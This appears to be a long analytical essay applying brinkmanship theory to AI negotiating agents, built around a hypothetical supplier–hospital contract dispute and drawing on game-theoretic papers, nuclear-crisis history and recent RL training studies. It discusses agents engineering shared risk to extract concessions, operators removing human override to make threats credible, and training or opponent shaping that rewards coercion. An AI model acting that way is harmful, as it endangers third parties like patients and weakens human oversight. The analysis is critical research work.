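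To deter the challenger, the defender must make fighting unattractive to it and be willing to fight if challenged. A higher n makes fighting less attractive to the challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight. Where both sides value the asset highly, as with West Germany in the Cold War, deterrence usually depends on the challenger's fear, and extra nuclear risk lets the defender get by with fewer troops. Where neither values it much, the defender is the first to become unwilling to fight, and a challenger who sees this can take the asset unopposed. Schram suggests this is one reason the United States did not use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, since raising the stakes might have made Washington less willing to stay in the war.

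The supplier's agent could make the same mistake. If blocking the extension worries the supplier more than it worries the hospital group, the group only has to wait for someone at the supplier to lose patience and sign.

Schram and Powell also disagree about how parties behave once there is a risk. Powell's later model, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), lets a challenger choose how much force to use and assumes that more force brings more risk. The challenger holds back when the defender is likely to be more resolute, and a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes very violent conflict less likely. That fits the limited war India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999. Schram argues that a party may instead use overwhelming force to end the fighting before an accident can happen. In 1956, some 30,000 Soviet troops invaded Hungary and defeated the revolution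 in eight days, although Soviet leaders worried that the crisis could bring a confrontation with the West.

One invasion is not enough to show that fear of escalation was the motive, since Moscow might have sent as many troops anyway. Schram also concedes that a heavier first attack, or the need to decide quickly, could raise the risk, and leaves that for later work. But the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require nuclear weapons. An agent that wants to limit the time its principal spends in danger may prefer one drastic step to weeks of mild pressure. Whether that is safer depends on whether the other side can respond in time.

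Schram's results are compatible with Nalebuff's. In Nalebuff's contest, the parties can leave at any moment, so they offset a faster danger by leaving sooner. In Schram's, they cannot leave once they start fighting, so they have to account for the danger beforehand. Two agents that can each sign an extension within seconds are closer to Nalebuff's case, at least until the stock gets so low that signing no longer helps.

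### How well the models fit software agents

None of these theorists was writing about negotiating software, so their models can be applied to it only by analogy. Schram comes closest, listing automated launch decisions among the factors that make a conflict more prone to accidents. Some of the models' assumptions look doubtful for an AI agent.

In Powell's model each side knows its own payoffs but is unsure of the other's, so the model leaves out the possibility that an agent misjudges its own side's losses. Schram assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs as well. The supplier's agent probably knows what a higher price is worth, because its instructions are about the price. But it may have no figure for the cost of an interruption, or its reward may count only part of the loss. If it put the cost of disaster at 100 instead of 380, it would calculate its resolve as 33 per cent. Against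 the opponent in Powell's illustrative case, it would then hold out until the risk reached about 22 per cent, although the right stopping point for its principal was 2.5 per cent.

The players also know the risk curve, so each can tell when the danger has reached the most that player will accept. In the Cuban crisis, even the leaders may have been unable to tell. Dixit and colleagues think it possible that both sides underestimated the risk until the near-collisions of the last two days. An agent might estimate the chance of an interruption quite well if it could see both the hospitals' stock and the delivery schedule. Usually the hospital group has the stock figures and the supplier has the schedule, and each has a reason to withhold its information while they bargain. An agent that thinks the risk is 2 per cent when it is 10 will hold out too long, however carefully it has worked out its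 bid. A risk limit would have the same problem, since an agent can obey one only if it can estimate the risk.

The assumption that there are only two parties is perhaps the weakest. Dixit and colleagues argue that the Cuban crisis involved more players than Kennedy and Khrushchev, since each led a coalition that he only partly controlled. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the Navy explicit instructions for a softer blockade, but it mostly followed its standard procedures. Fidel Castro, nominally on Khrushchev's side, ordered his gunners to fire on American planes and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. Such divisions make it easier to practise brinkmanship, but they also make it harder to stop.

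The supplier's agent also has a coalition behind it. A sales manager can overrule it, a separate program may schedule the lorries, and other customers may be bidding for the same stock. In Powell's model, the risk stops growing when a player quits. But if the supplier's agent signs the extension at 2.5 per cent after the scheduling program has sent the week's deliveries elsewhere, the risk will keep growing even though the dispute is over.

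## Who gains and who bears the loss

In many disputes only one side wants a change. Suppose the hospital group would extend the contract at the old price, but the supplier's agent blocks the extension to get a higher one. If the group refuses, there is some chance of an interruption. If none happens, the supplier's agent gives up and signs at the old price. This one-sided threat is simpler than a contest in which both sides hold out, so it is easier to see who loses when the supplier gains.

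### Large enough to work, small enough to bear

*Brinkmanship*, a chapter of Dixit and Skeath's textbook *Games of Strategy*, sets two conditions for such a threat. The effectiveness condition is a lower limit on the risk, which must be high enough that the target would rather give way than run it. The acceptability condition is an upper limit. The risk must be low enough that the threatener does better, on average, by making the threat than by not making it, even though some targets will never give way.

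In the supply dispute, the rise would be worth 20 to the supplier and cost the hospital group 20, and an interruption would cost each firm 380 (in thousands of pounds, as before). Let q be the chance of an interruption if the group refuses. Refusing then costs the group 380q on average, so it gives way only if

380q > 20, which means q > 20/380, or about 5.3 per cent.

Now suppose that a share h of hospital groups would never give way, perhaps because their boards have ruled out any price rise, and that the supplier's agent cannot tell which kind it faces. The threat wins 20 with probability 1 − h and costs 380q with probability h. It is worth making if

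20(1 − h) > 380hq, which means q < 20(1 − h)/(380h).

When h is 0.2, the upper limit is about 21 per cent. Any risk between 5.3 and 21 per cent passes both tests, and the smallest of these is best for the supplier, as in Schelling's model. As h rises, the upper limit falls, and it reaches the lower limit when h is one half. When h is above one half, any risk large enough to work exceeds the upper limit.

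The cut-off is one half only because the two firms have the same amounts at stake. In the chapter's example, the Cuban missile crisis, it is lower. The chapter's scores, which it describes as rough guesswork, give the United States 1 if the Soviets withdraw their missiles, −2 if the missiles stay and −10 for nuclear war. An ordinary Soviet leadership gets 2 for keeping the missiles, −4 for withdrawing and −8 for war, while a hard-line one would prefer war to withdrawal. With these scores, the ordinary leadership backs down only if the threatened chance of war is above 60 per cent. The United States can accept that much risk only if the chance that it faces hard-liners is below 38 per cent. If that chance is below 27 per cent, it could even accept a threat of certain war.

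A partial threat is therefore worth making, and a certain one is not, only when the chance that the Soviets are hard-liners is between 27 and 38 per cent. The chapter places Kennedy in or just above this narrow range by treating his estimate of the odds of war, between one in three and even, as that chance. The fit is loose because he was estimating something different, but the example shows how little room for error there can be. Kennedy might have aimed for a 65 per cent risk and got 80 because General LeMay exceeded his orders. Or the Soviets might have minded the humiliation of withdrawing slightly more than he thought (−5 instead of −4), in which case a 65 per cent risk would not have made them withdraw.

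The supplier's agent could make the same kind of mistake. If giving way would really cost the hospital group 25, perhaps because other suppliers would then ask for more too, the group will accept any risk below 6.6 per cent. A 6 per cent threat would fail, and the supplier would lose 22.8 on average with no chance of a gain.

The chapter's remedy is to start with a risk that is almost certainly too small and raise it in steps until somebody backs down. This avoids starting too high, but any step could still lead to disaster. The odds also get worse as timid targets drop out. In their thirteen-day model of the crisis, Dixit and colleagues assume that one target in ten would never concede, but by the last two days these make up more than half of those left. An agent that raises the risk because its last threat failed should first check whether h is still 0.2.

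### Adding up the gains and losses

Suppose the supplier's agent threatens a 6 per cent risk when h is 0.2, so the overall chance of an interruption is 1.2 per cent. Suppose also that the patients' total loss from an interruption would be 1,600, if cancelled operations can be given a value.

| | Group gives way (80%) | Group never gives way (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | +20 | −22.8 | +11.4 |
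| Hospital group | −20 | −22.8 | −20.6 |
| Patients | 0 | −96 | −19.2 |
| Everyone | 0 | −141.6 | −28.3 |

On average, the supplier gains from the threat and everybody else loses. The patients lose almost as much as the hospital group, although they have no say in the price and get nothing if the threat works.

Using deliberate risk in a dispute over price alone can never produce a net gain overall. When the group gives way, the higher price moves 20 from one firm to the other, so the two amounts cancel. That leaves the expected damage, hq × (380 + 380 + 1,600), which is zero at best, if every target gives way and nothing goes wrong. A more skilful agent can only reduce this damage.

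The true total is probably worse than −28.3, because even a threat that works can have side effects. The United States did not default during the 2011 dispute over its debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, but *Brinkmanship* notes that US bonds were downgraded afterwards. A hospital group frightened by one threat might spend money on extra stock or a second supplier.

The two firms' combined gain could be positive if the concession created value, for example if the supplier's agent wanted the group to accept a less wasteful delivery schedule. With the same risk, the threat would break even only if the new schedule were worth at least 35.4 to the two firms together. But with that much to share, the supplier could offer the group part of the saving instead of threatening it.

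### When a party counts the outsiders' losses

The supplier's resolve was 10 per cent when disaster meant a loss of 380. If its agent treats the patients' losses as its own, disaster means a loss of 1,980, and its resolve falls to

(20 + 20)/(20 + 1,980) = 40/2,000 = 2 per cent.

The one-sided threat disappears altogether. With h at 0.2, the most risk the supplier's agent could accept drops from 21 per cent to 4, which is too little to move the hospital group. Some risk would pass both tests only if fewer than about 16 per cent of groups never gave way. (Whether it is wrong to endanger patients without their consent, whatever the totals, is a separate question.)

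But a party that cares about outsiders is also easier to threaten. A hospital group presumably cares about its patients, and if it counts their losses in full, a risk just above 1 per cent is enough to make it pay. A supplier that ignores the patients could threaten a 1.1 per cent risk and gain 15.2 on average, compared with 11.4 from the larger threat. The total damage would be smaller, at about 5.2, but the supplier would be more tempted to make the threat, and it would be profiting from the hospital group's concern for patients the supplier itself ignores.

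### Threats that break a deadlock

The best argument for brinkmanship is that it can get stuck talks moving. Delay also does harm, and a deadlock may last because each side is waiting for something better. *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise* (Herrera, Macé and Núñez, 2023) was written with Brexit in mind. The British Parliament rejected a withdrawal agreement three times in 2019, and the European Union extended the deadline each time. The prospect of voting again on a different deal made the factions less willing to compromise. That summer Boris Johnson, the new prime minister, vowed to leave by 31 October "do or die".

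In their model, two parties consider randomly drawn proposals one at a time. Every proposal would leave both parties at least as well off as no deal, but whatever one party gains by switching to a different proposal, the other loses. A proposal takes effect only if both accept it. Otherwise they wait for the next one, and delay makes any deal worth less. With brinkmanship, each rejection also has a small, fixed chance of setting off a crisis, which is worse for both parties than having no deal yet.

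The threat makes the parties less choosy overall, so they agree on more of the proposals that come up. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that both would accept the next proposal. The average of the two parties' payoffs turns out to be

1 − λ + λ²,

which is lowest when λ is one half. A small threat always raises λ. If the parties would already accept more than half of all proposals, this increases their average payoff. If they would accept fewer than half, it reduces it. So the threat does joint harm in exactly the talks where a push seems most necessary.

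Deadlocked parties reject many proposals, and each rejection risks a crisis. In this model, parties are choosy because they lose little by waiting, so they also gain little from a quicker agreement. By the paper's formula, they accept more than half of all proposals only if each round of delay destroys more than a third of a deal's value. Two software agents that can exchange new terms in minutes normally lose far less than that per round, though they might lose that much once the shelves are almost empty.

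One party can still gain. In one of the paper's examples, each round of delay costs 1 per cent of a deal's value, and an average deal is worth 1 to each party. Compared with having no deal, a crisis costs one party 0.2 and the other 0.8. Putting a 1 per cent chance of crisis after each rejection into the formulas gives these results:

| | No threat | 1% threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both accept a proposal | 10% | 15% |
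| Chance that the talks end in a crisis | 0 | 5.4% |
| Payoff of the party with less to lose | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Payoff of the party with more to lose | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Average payoff | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The party with less to lose uses the other's fear to get better terms, which more than make up for its share of the risk. Herrera and colleagues prove that when the deadlock is bad enough, any difference in what the parties stand to lose gives the less exposed one a reason to make the threat. The difference can be a matter of perception, such as which side voters would blame.

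When the deadlock is mild and the parties have nearly equal amounts to lose, both can gain from deliberate risk. If each round of delay halves a deal's value, a 5 per cent threat can raise the average payoff from 0.764 to 0.775, with a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in a crisis. But the model includes only the two parties. If the crisis harmed outsiders as much as it harmed both parties together, that harm would cancel nearly all of this gain. In the supply dispute, the patients stand to lose about twice as much as the two firms.

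The paper acknowledges that its model uses random proposals and a fixed level of danger partly to keep the mathematics manageable. Random proposals suit a parliament, which has to vote on whatever the negotiators bring back. They suit the supply dispute less well, because the agents write their own offers and could look for terms that both firms would accept. The argument for brinkmanship as a cure for deadlock therefore seems sound, but only when delay is harmful, both parties are about equally exposed to the disaster, and the disaster would harm few outsiders.

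### Why a target may refuse

In Herrera and colleagues' model, the talks end with the first agreement. But firms that renew a contract every year also have to consider how a concession now will hurt them later. Hwang (2025) argues in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* that this is why brinkmanship so often fails.

In Hwang's model, a proposer makes an offer in every period, with no final period, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing for that period. Hwang calls this the disaster, but it is more like a strike than an interruption on the wards. The danger also comes from the responder's refusal rather than an accident, so the proposer's tactic is a low offer that some responders are sure to reject. Still, the responder's reasons for refusing would also apply to a threat of shared risk.

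Suppose the supplier's agent proposes terms each year. A weak hospital group would pay the full price if it had to, while a tough one insists on a discount of 20. If the group accepts a poor offer in the first year, it reveals that it is weak, and the agent never offers a discount again. Hwang calls this a ratchet effect. If the group refuses, the agent treats it as tough and, if the supplier can afford it, offers the full discount every year after that. So even a weak group has a reason to refuse.

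To win over a weak group, the first offer has to make up for the discounts it would be giving up. In Hwang's notation, δ (delta) is the value today of a pound next year, and f is the chance that the supplier can afford the full discount. The first year's discount must then be at least

20 × fδ/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.9 and f is 0.1, that comes to 18, nearly all of the discount the supplier was trying to avoid. If f is above one in nine, the figure passes 20 and the tactic cannot work, because a tough group would also accept an offer that good, so acceptance would not show which kind of group it was.

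The proposer also has to like risk. In the example that Hwang plots, a proposer who is indifferent to risk makes an offer that every kind of responder will accept. But where proposers usually make such safe offers, responders assume a low offer means the proposer can't afford more, and they accept it without asking to be compensated, which makes a dishonest low offer more tempting.

Hwang's main evidence comes from American politics. President Trump began the 2018–19 government shutdown when Democrats refused to fund a wall on the Mexican border, and the deal that ended it did not fund the wall. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, argued that if the shutdown worked, Trump would use the same method for later demands. Her reasoning fits the model well, but the cases may understate how often the tactic works. When a target gives way on the first day, there is no crisis, so a list of famous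 crises will contain too many failures.

The model is probably a better guide to who will resist. A target is more likely to give in if it cares little about the future, if later bad offers would do it little harm, or if it believes the other side cannot afford better terms. A hospital group buying once from a stranger has less reason to hold out than one that must renew with the same supplier every year.

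### Refusing to hear the offer

Hwang also considers a responder who announces a threshold before the talks begin and automatically rejects anything below it, unread. Hwang's example is a union whose leader has no authority to accept less than $10 an hour and discards lower offers, and whose members refuse to talk to the firm directly. The union can drop the threshold altogether, but it can't lower it to $9 and expect anyone to believe the new figure. The proposer can no longer learn whether the responder is weak by making a low offer, so there is no point in making one.

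The rule loses the responder some deals. In the equilibrium that Hwang describes, the responder sets the threshold at the most that a prosperous proposer could pay, so it gets excellent terms from prosperous proposers and no deal from struggling ones, year after year. This makes sense only if enough proposers are prosperous. For example, if a prosperous supplier could afford a discount of 30 and a struggling one only 5, at least one in six would have to be prosperous.

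A more modest condition is easier to meet. Hwang suggests that both sides might accept a return to the status quo. The hospital group's agent could announce that it will not open any price offer until the supplier signs the extension. This asks the supplier only to continue what it was already giving, and signing removes the danger.

A group that really binds itself in this way becomes one of the targets that never give way. If more than half of all groups did so, and suppliers knew it, suppliers would no longer gain from threats like the one in the table of gains and losses. But if a supplier's agent still made the threat because it had misjudged the odds or not understood the announcement, it would do more damage. With h at 0.6 instead of 0.2, a 6 per cent threat would lead to an interruption 3.6 per cent of the time instead of 1.2, and the total expected loss would be 85 instead of 28.3.

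## Where the danger would come from when an AI agent negotiates

Deliberate risk wins a concession only if something could go wrong that neither agent would choose. If the supplier's agent fully controlled the deliveries and served its principal well, the actual risk would be zero, not 6 per cent.

### What is left to chance

According to Pauly and McDermott, Powell objected in 1985 that Schelling's theory fits only crises in which leaders have lost control of escalation. Where leaders keep control, each can take a limited step and stop, and nobody has a reason to take the last step. The threat then depends on somebody acting irrationally, which Powell found so implausible that "there is nothing to be left to chance". His later auction models avoid this problem by assuming that the danger grows by itself while a crisis lasts.

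Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can make the choice themselves and still leave much to chance. They trace the danger to accidents, weak self-control and a lack of control over other people. They replace Schelling's slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and has to decide whether to climb back or jump further.

The decision to go to war is hard to predict because it depends on the leader's state of mind. Anger makes people take more risks and feel surer of winning, while fear does the opposite. Even a calm leader can choose war because of a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States hastily turned early-warning radars to face south, and they were prone to false missile warnings. A local commander or an ally may also act before the leader has a chance to decide.

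Other scholars doubted whether this rescues the theory. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a round table that shares the article's title, Joshua Rovner suggested that such threats may neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott answered that they agreed in principle but thought the net effect unclear. Jacques Hymans cited the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument about July 1914. In Trachtenberg's view, the German chancellor gave up trying to direct events, which was "only an abdication of control" rather than a loss of it. A sales manager who watches an agent block the contract extension for two weeks without intervening is doing much the same.

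### What could go wrong with an agent

Pauly and McDermott limit their argument to nuclear crises and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. Of their three sources of danger, some apply to an AI agent better than others.

Accidents are the source of danger that applies most directly to AI agents. The agent might read a stock report of 400 boxes as 4,000, conclude that the wards have weeks of supplies left, and keep blocking the extension. The interruption would then happen without anyone deciding on it, so no one would have a last chance to prevent it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of an American attack to be false in September 1983 and did not pass it on. An agent that acts on its data within seconds has no such human check unless its principal adds one.

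A fault gives the supplier no leverage if the hospital group cannot see it. If the supplier finds a fault and leaves it in place to frighten the group, the risk becomes deliberate.

Weak self-control is a looser analogy. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same agent, given the same messages, may hold out on one run and sign on another. This resembles a leader's temper only a little, because a leader gets angry in response to provocation, and an opponent can guess roughly what will provoke him. The randomness in a model's output isn't a response to provocation, and the model's operator can reduce it. A model might also reproduce the vengeful bargaining found in the human writing it was trained on. Experiments can test this, and researchers have staged accidents in simulated crises to see what models do. In any case, an erratic agent is bad at making threats, for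 the same reason that Nixon's pose was a poor threat.

A better-founded version of the point draws on *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes agents that form their negotiating strategy only while negotiating. A principal may have promised to deal fairly, but whether it does depends on how its agent interprets that promise during the negotiation. The supplier then cannot be sure what its own agent will do, and it can truthfully tell the hospital group so.

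The danger can come from a lack of control over others, which applies to an AI agent at least as well as to a general. Pauly and McDermott describe the French General Montcalm's 1757 siege of Fort William Henry, a British fort in North America. Montcalm warned the defenders that once his cannon had fired, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. The allies had canoed hundreds of miles for plunder, their only pay, and felt that the terms cheated them of it. As Montcalm had warned, he could not restrain them, even after the surrender. Some of them attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties.

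An agent's messages also prompt other people and programs to act. Suppose the supplier's agent hints that deliveries may stop, and the hint reaches the wards. Nurses start keeping spare gauze in their own cupboards, and the central store runs out days before anyone expected. If the supplier's agent then signs the extension, the nurses may not believe it. Pauly and McDermott cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that leaders think their opponents are more united than they are. The hospital group could likewise mistake a delivery missed through a scheduling program's error for deliberate pressure.

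Speed makes these dangers worse. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped erase about a trillion dollars from the value of American shares within minutes. The market recovered, but a cancelled operation is harder to put right.

### Why an agent's threat can be easier to believe

The case for delegation goes back to a 1956 essay by Schelling, which later became the chapter that separates threats from warnings. Its central idea is that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he came up with this as a student while reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of it.

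In the essay's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he just says he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer is an agent for a board of directors that has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows this and would rather sell at that price than not at all, the agent gets the house for $16,000. An agent can also help if it has its own reasons to be tough. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than its customer, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases.

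An AI agent could combine these advantages. Its operator can write the price limit into code that the other side may be able to inspect. The supplier may have nobody who can change the instructions before Friday. If the agent's reward depends only on the price, the agent loses nothing by carrying on, however much its principal loses.

How much inspection proves depends on the software. Any programmer could read the few lines that lock a warehouse door, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. The hospital group could run a copy of the supplier's agent a thousand times to see when it concedes, but it would still have to trust that the supplier was using the same version in the actual negotiation.

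Schelling also saw how an opponent might get around a commitment. Suppose the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, since he gets nothing if the house sells at $16,000. So the commitment has only moved the negotiation to the person who can undo it. With an AI agent, that person is whoever can override the agent. If the hospital group knows that the supplier's sales manager has the password, it will stop arguing with the agent and call the sales manager.

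A commitment can have some effect without being absolute. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, follows Schelling in treating the power to commit as dependent on how hard it is to back down. An override that needed a board vote and a week's notice would make backing down harder, and the supplier could still claim to have a human in charge.

### What people believe about automated threats

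Schwartz and Horowitz applied the argument to the extreme case of a computer that can launch nuclear weapons. A program would not hold back from a suicidal launch unless its makers had designed it to, so a leader's threat should be more believable if the decision is left to the program. The nearest real system was the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so the final decision was still a person's.

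In September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would have the final say, with an AI system launching automatically if it detected such a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real.

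A second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the sentences about who had the final say, because a real system might well include an override. The third study used this milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024, and each MP saw both versions in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
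| Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake if NATO holds back | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for Putin's own threat. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defying the automated threat, so automation did not make it irresistible.

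Puzzlingly, the MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat, even though they thought it no more likely to end in a strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought voters would forgive them for backing down to a machine. The researchers describe the incentive to automate as somewhat limited because the MPs did not find automation more credible.

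The second study doesn't prove that a possible override weakens a threat, even though the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. A sentence had been removed from both versions, the samples were different, and the MPs backed down under the same milder wording.

Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of a mistaken launch might help the threatener by making the target keener to back down. In the first study, however, automation raised the perceived danger of an accident by about as much when the target backed down as when it defied the threat. On those averages, backing down reduced the perceived danger no more with the computer in control than with Putin in control. It would reduce the danger more only if it got the system switched off.

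All three studies tell respondents that the automated system exists and works. A hospital group would usually have only the supplier's word for it.

### The human who can call it off

The same reasoning creates a problem for oversight. Suppose the supplier's agent creates a 6 per cent risk of an interruption, just above the 5.3 per cent that would make the hospital group pay. Let k be the chance, as the group sees it, that a manager at the supplier would step in and restore deliveries before any ward ran short. The group then faces a risk of only

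6% × (1 − k),

which drops below 5.3 per cent once k passes about 12 per cent. A one-in-seven chance of a sensible manager is enough to spoil the threat.

A fifth of hospital groups never give way. If the threat works on the rest, it is worth an average of £11,400 to the supplier, but it is worth nothing if everyone expects the manager to step in. So the supplier has a reason to remove the manager's access and make sure the hospital group knows.

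The supplier also has a reason to keep the manager, because an agent that nobody can stop will carry through its mistakes too. If those mistakes raised the overall chance of an interruption by three percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the gain. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise expect that many leaders would hate to give up personal control. The temptation to give it up is therefore strongest for a principal that trusts its software and bears little of the damage when it fails.

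A human stop also doesn't always remove the other side's fear. The manager can order the agent to sign, but cannot mend a lorry that broke down overnight or refill a store that the nurses have emptied. A stop therefore weakens an outright threat to halt deliveries more than it weakens a risk that is already partly outside the supplier's control. If both sides expect the manager to remove half the danger, the supplier's agent has to create a risk above 10.5 per cent to get the same effect. If the manager is then on holiday that week, the full risk remains.

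Managers may also be present and do nothing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

A human in charge may be more dangerous than the agent. If Pauly and McDermott are right, much of the fear in a crisis comes from people who might lash out. If a steady program replaces a furious sales manager, and the hospital group can see that it always signs in time, Powell's objection applies in full, and the threat disappears along with most of the danger. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which people behaved more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. Delegation seems to have stopped them from changing course in the heat of the moment.

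Visible code can prove restraint in other ways. It can show the hospital group how much risk the supplier's agent will run, so that the less resolute side can concede at once, as in Powell's auction. The supplier could also show that its agent cannot hold back a delivery. Schelling noticed trucks with signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, so a robber would gain nothing by threatening the driver. These safer commitments must also be believable. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) makes that a condition for surrogate goals, which are added goals meant to draw threats towards something whose loss does not hurt the principal.

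Removing the human is most dangerous when both firms do it at once. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, where a signed offer binds its sender before the other has read it. If both sign on the same day at different prices, there is no sale, although each would have accepted the other's price. Whoever is known to be out of reach has the advantage, so each has a reason to stop answering letters. Two firms could likewise lock their agents to incompatible prices on the same morning. The stocks would keep running down, and only someone able to unlock one of the agents could keep the wards supplied.

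## Whether training would teach an agent to create risk

An agent could learn to use deliberate risk without anyone telling it to. Developers can improve a negotiating agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent bargains many times, a program scores each result, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If blocking the contract extension brings higher scores, the agent will block it more often, even if nobody at the supplier thought of the tactic.

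### How a score becomes a habit

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, describe a common version of the method. They trained two open language models to buy and sell goods against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that stayed the same throughout. Each training step works roughly like this:

1. The model plays the same negotiation eight times, with the same item and price limits. Its choice of words is partly random, so the runs differ.
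2. A program scores each run.
3. The program subtracts the average of the eight scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.
4. It makes the model more likely to produce the words of the runs that beat the average, and less likely to produce the words of the others. The further a run is from the average, the bigger the change.

The method also limits how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from its starting behaviour.

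Suppose the supplier's agent signs the extension in six of its eight runs and wins a price rise of 5 each time (in thousands of pounds, as before). In the other two it blocks the extension and wins 20. The average is 8.75, so each blocked run scores +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The next version of the agent will block more often. The method does not identify which message won the rise, so it credits the whole run, and a polite greeting gets as much credit as the block.

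The argument that training would encourage brinkmanship has four premises:

1. Training rewards the agent for the terms it wins.
2. Creating a shared risk wins better terms from partners who give way.
3. The reward understates the cost of a disaster.
4. The agent can discover the tactic.

If all four are true, training would make the agent more likely to create risk. Whether they are true depends mostly on how the developer sets up the training.

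### What the reward pays for

Developers of specialised negotiators tend to reward them for the terms they win. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on 802 products and scored it by how much of the possible saving it captured. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had agents trade goods such as rice and soap and rewarded each buyer and seller for its own profit.

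An agent can raise a score like this by finding a better deal for both sides or by taking more from the other side. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) measured both in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* They trained seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, and scored each contract only by its value to the seller. In the main comparison, the buyers' losses came to 88 and 93 per cent of what the two largest sellers gained from training. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the figure fell to about half, and the two sides together did better than before. Rewarding an agent only for its own side's terms can therefore still produce an agent that finds some joint gains, but the reward does nothing to discourage it from taking from the other side.

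The best evidence against the premise comes from Bergemann and colleagues, who first trained their models to imitate another model's negotiations. This made the larger model a tough seller. It captured a much bigger share of the gains when it made a deal, but it closed only 49 per cent of possible deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99 per cent and returned the seller's share almost to where it had started. The researchers think the model learned to agree because of the reward, which gave a loss-making deal the same zero for profit as no deal, so agreeing could never lower that part of the score.

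A small change in the scoring can thus produce an agent that gives in too easily instead of one that bullies. But a supplier would probably not keep such an agent for long. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that undesirable behaviour can come from the choices of the people who deploy agents as well as from training. If firms keep whichever agent gets the best prices, they are rewarding agents for the terms they win, even if the developer did not.

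### Which partners make risk pay

The 6 per cent threat described earlier wins the supplier 20 if the hospital group gives way and costs it 22.8 on average if the group refuses. Training against a mixture of partners who yield and partners who refuse would reward the threat only if more than about 53 per cent of them gave way. Training against partners who never yield would teach the agent to stop using the tactic.

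The partners in recent experiments probably give way more easily than real firms. Tabacof and Joglekar told both sides that any deal better than their limit beats no deal. In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, no agent remembered earlier negotiations, so none had a reason to refuse a bad offer in order to get a better price the next year. That was the main reason for refusing in Hwang's model. An agent that learns from such partners may expect hospital groups to give way more often than they will.

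Liu and colleagues' trained buyer captured much more of the possible saving against some sellers than others. On a scale where 1 means capturing all of it, the buyer averaged 0.70 against a seller that begged for a higher price and 0.12 against one that refused nearly everything.

An agent can teach a partner to give way if the partner is also learning. In this approach, called opponent shaping, the agent chooses its moves partly for their effect on what the partner will learn. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested it in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using a small language model in repeated games of Chicken. When two ordinary learners trained together, one ended up swerving and the other going straight, but which one swerved varied from run to run. Each averaged 2 points a round across all the runs.

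The researchers then gave one agent a summary of past play and let it update only after its opponent had updated several times, so that it could learn how its moves changed the opponent. This "shaper" soon stopped swerving, and its opponent learned to swerve. The shaper averaged 2.98 points a round, and its opponent averaged 1.01. The shaper did almost as well against opponents that at first swerved only about a quarter of the time. An ordinary learner given the same kind of summary did not get this result, so the extra information alone does not explain the shaper's success. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) had already described the strategy and compared it to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

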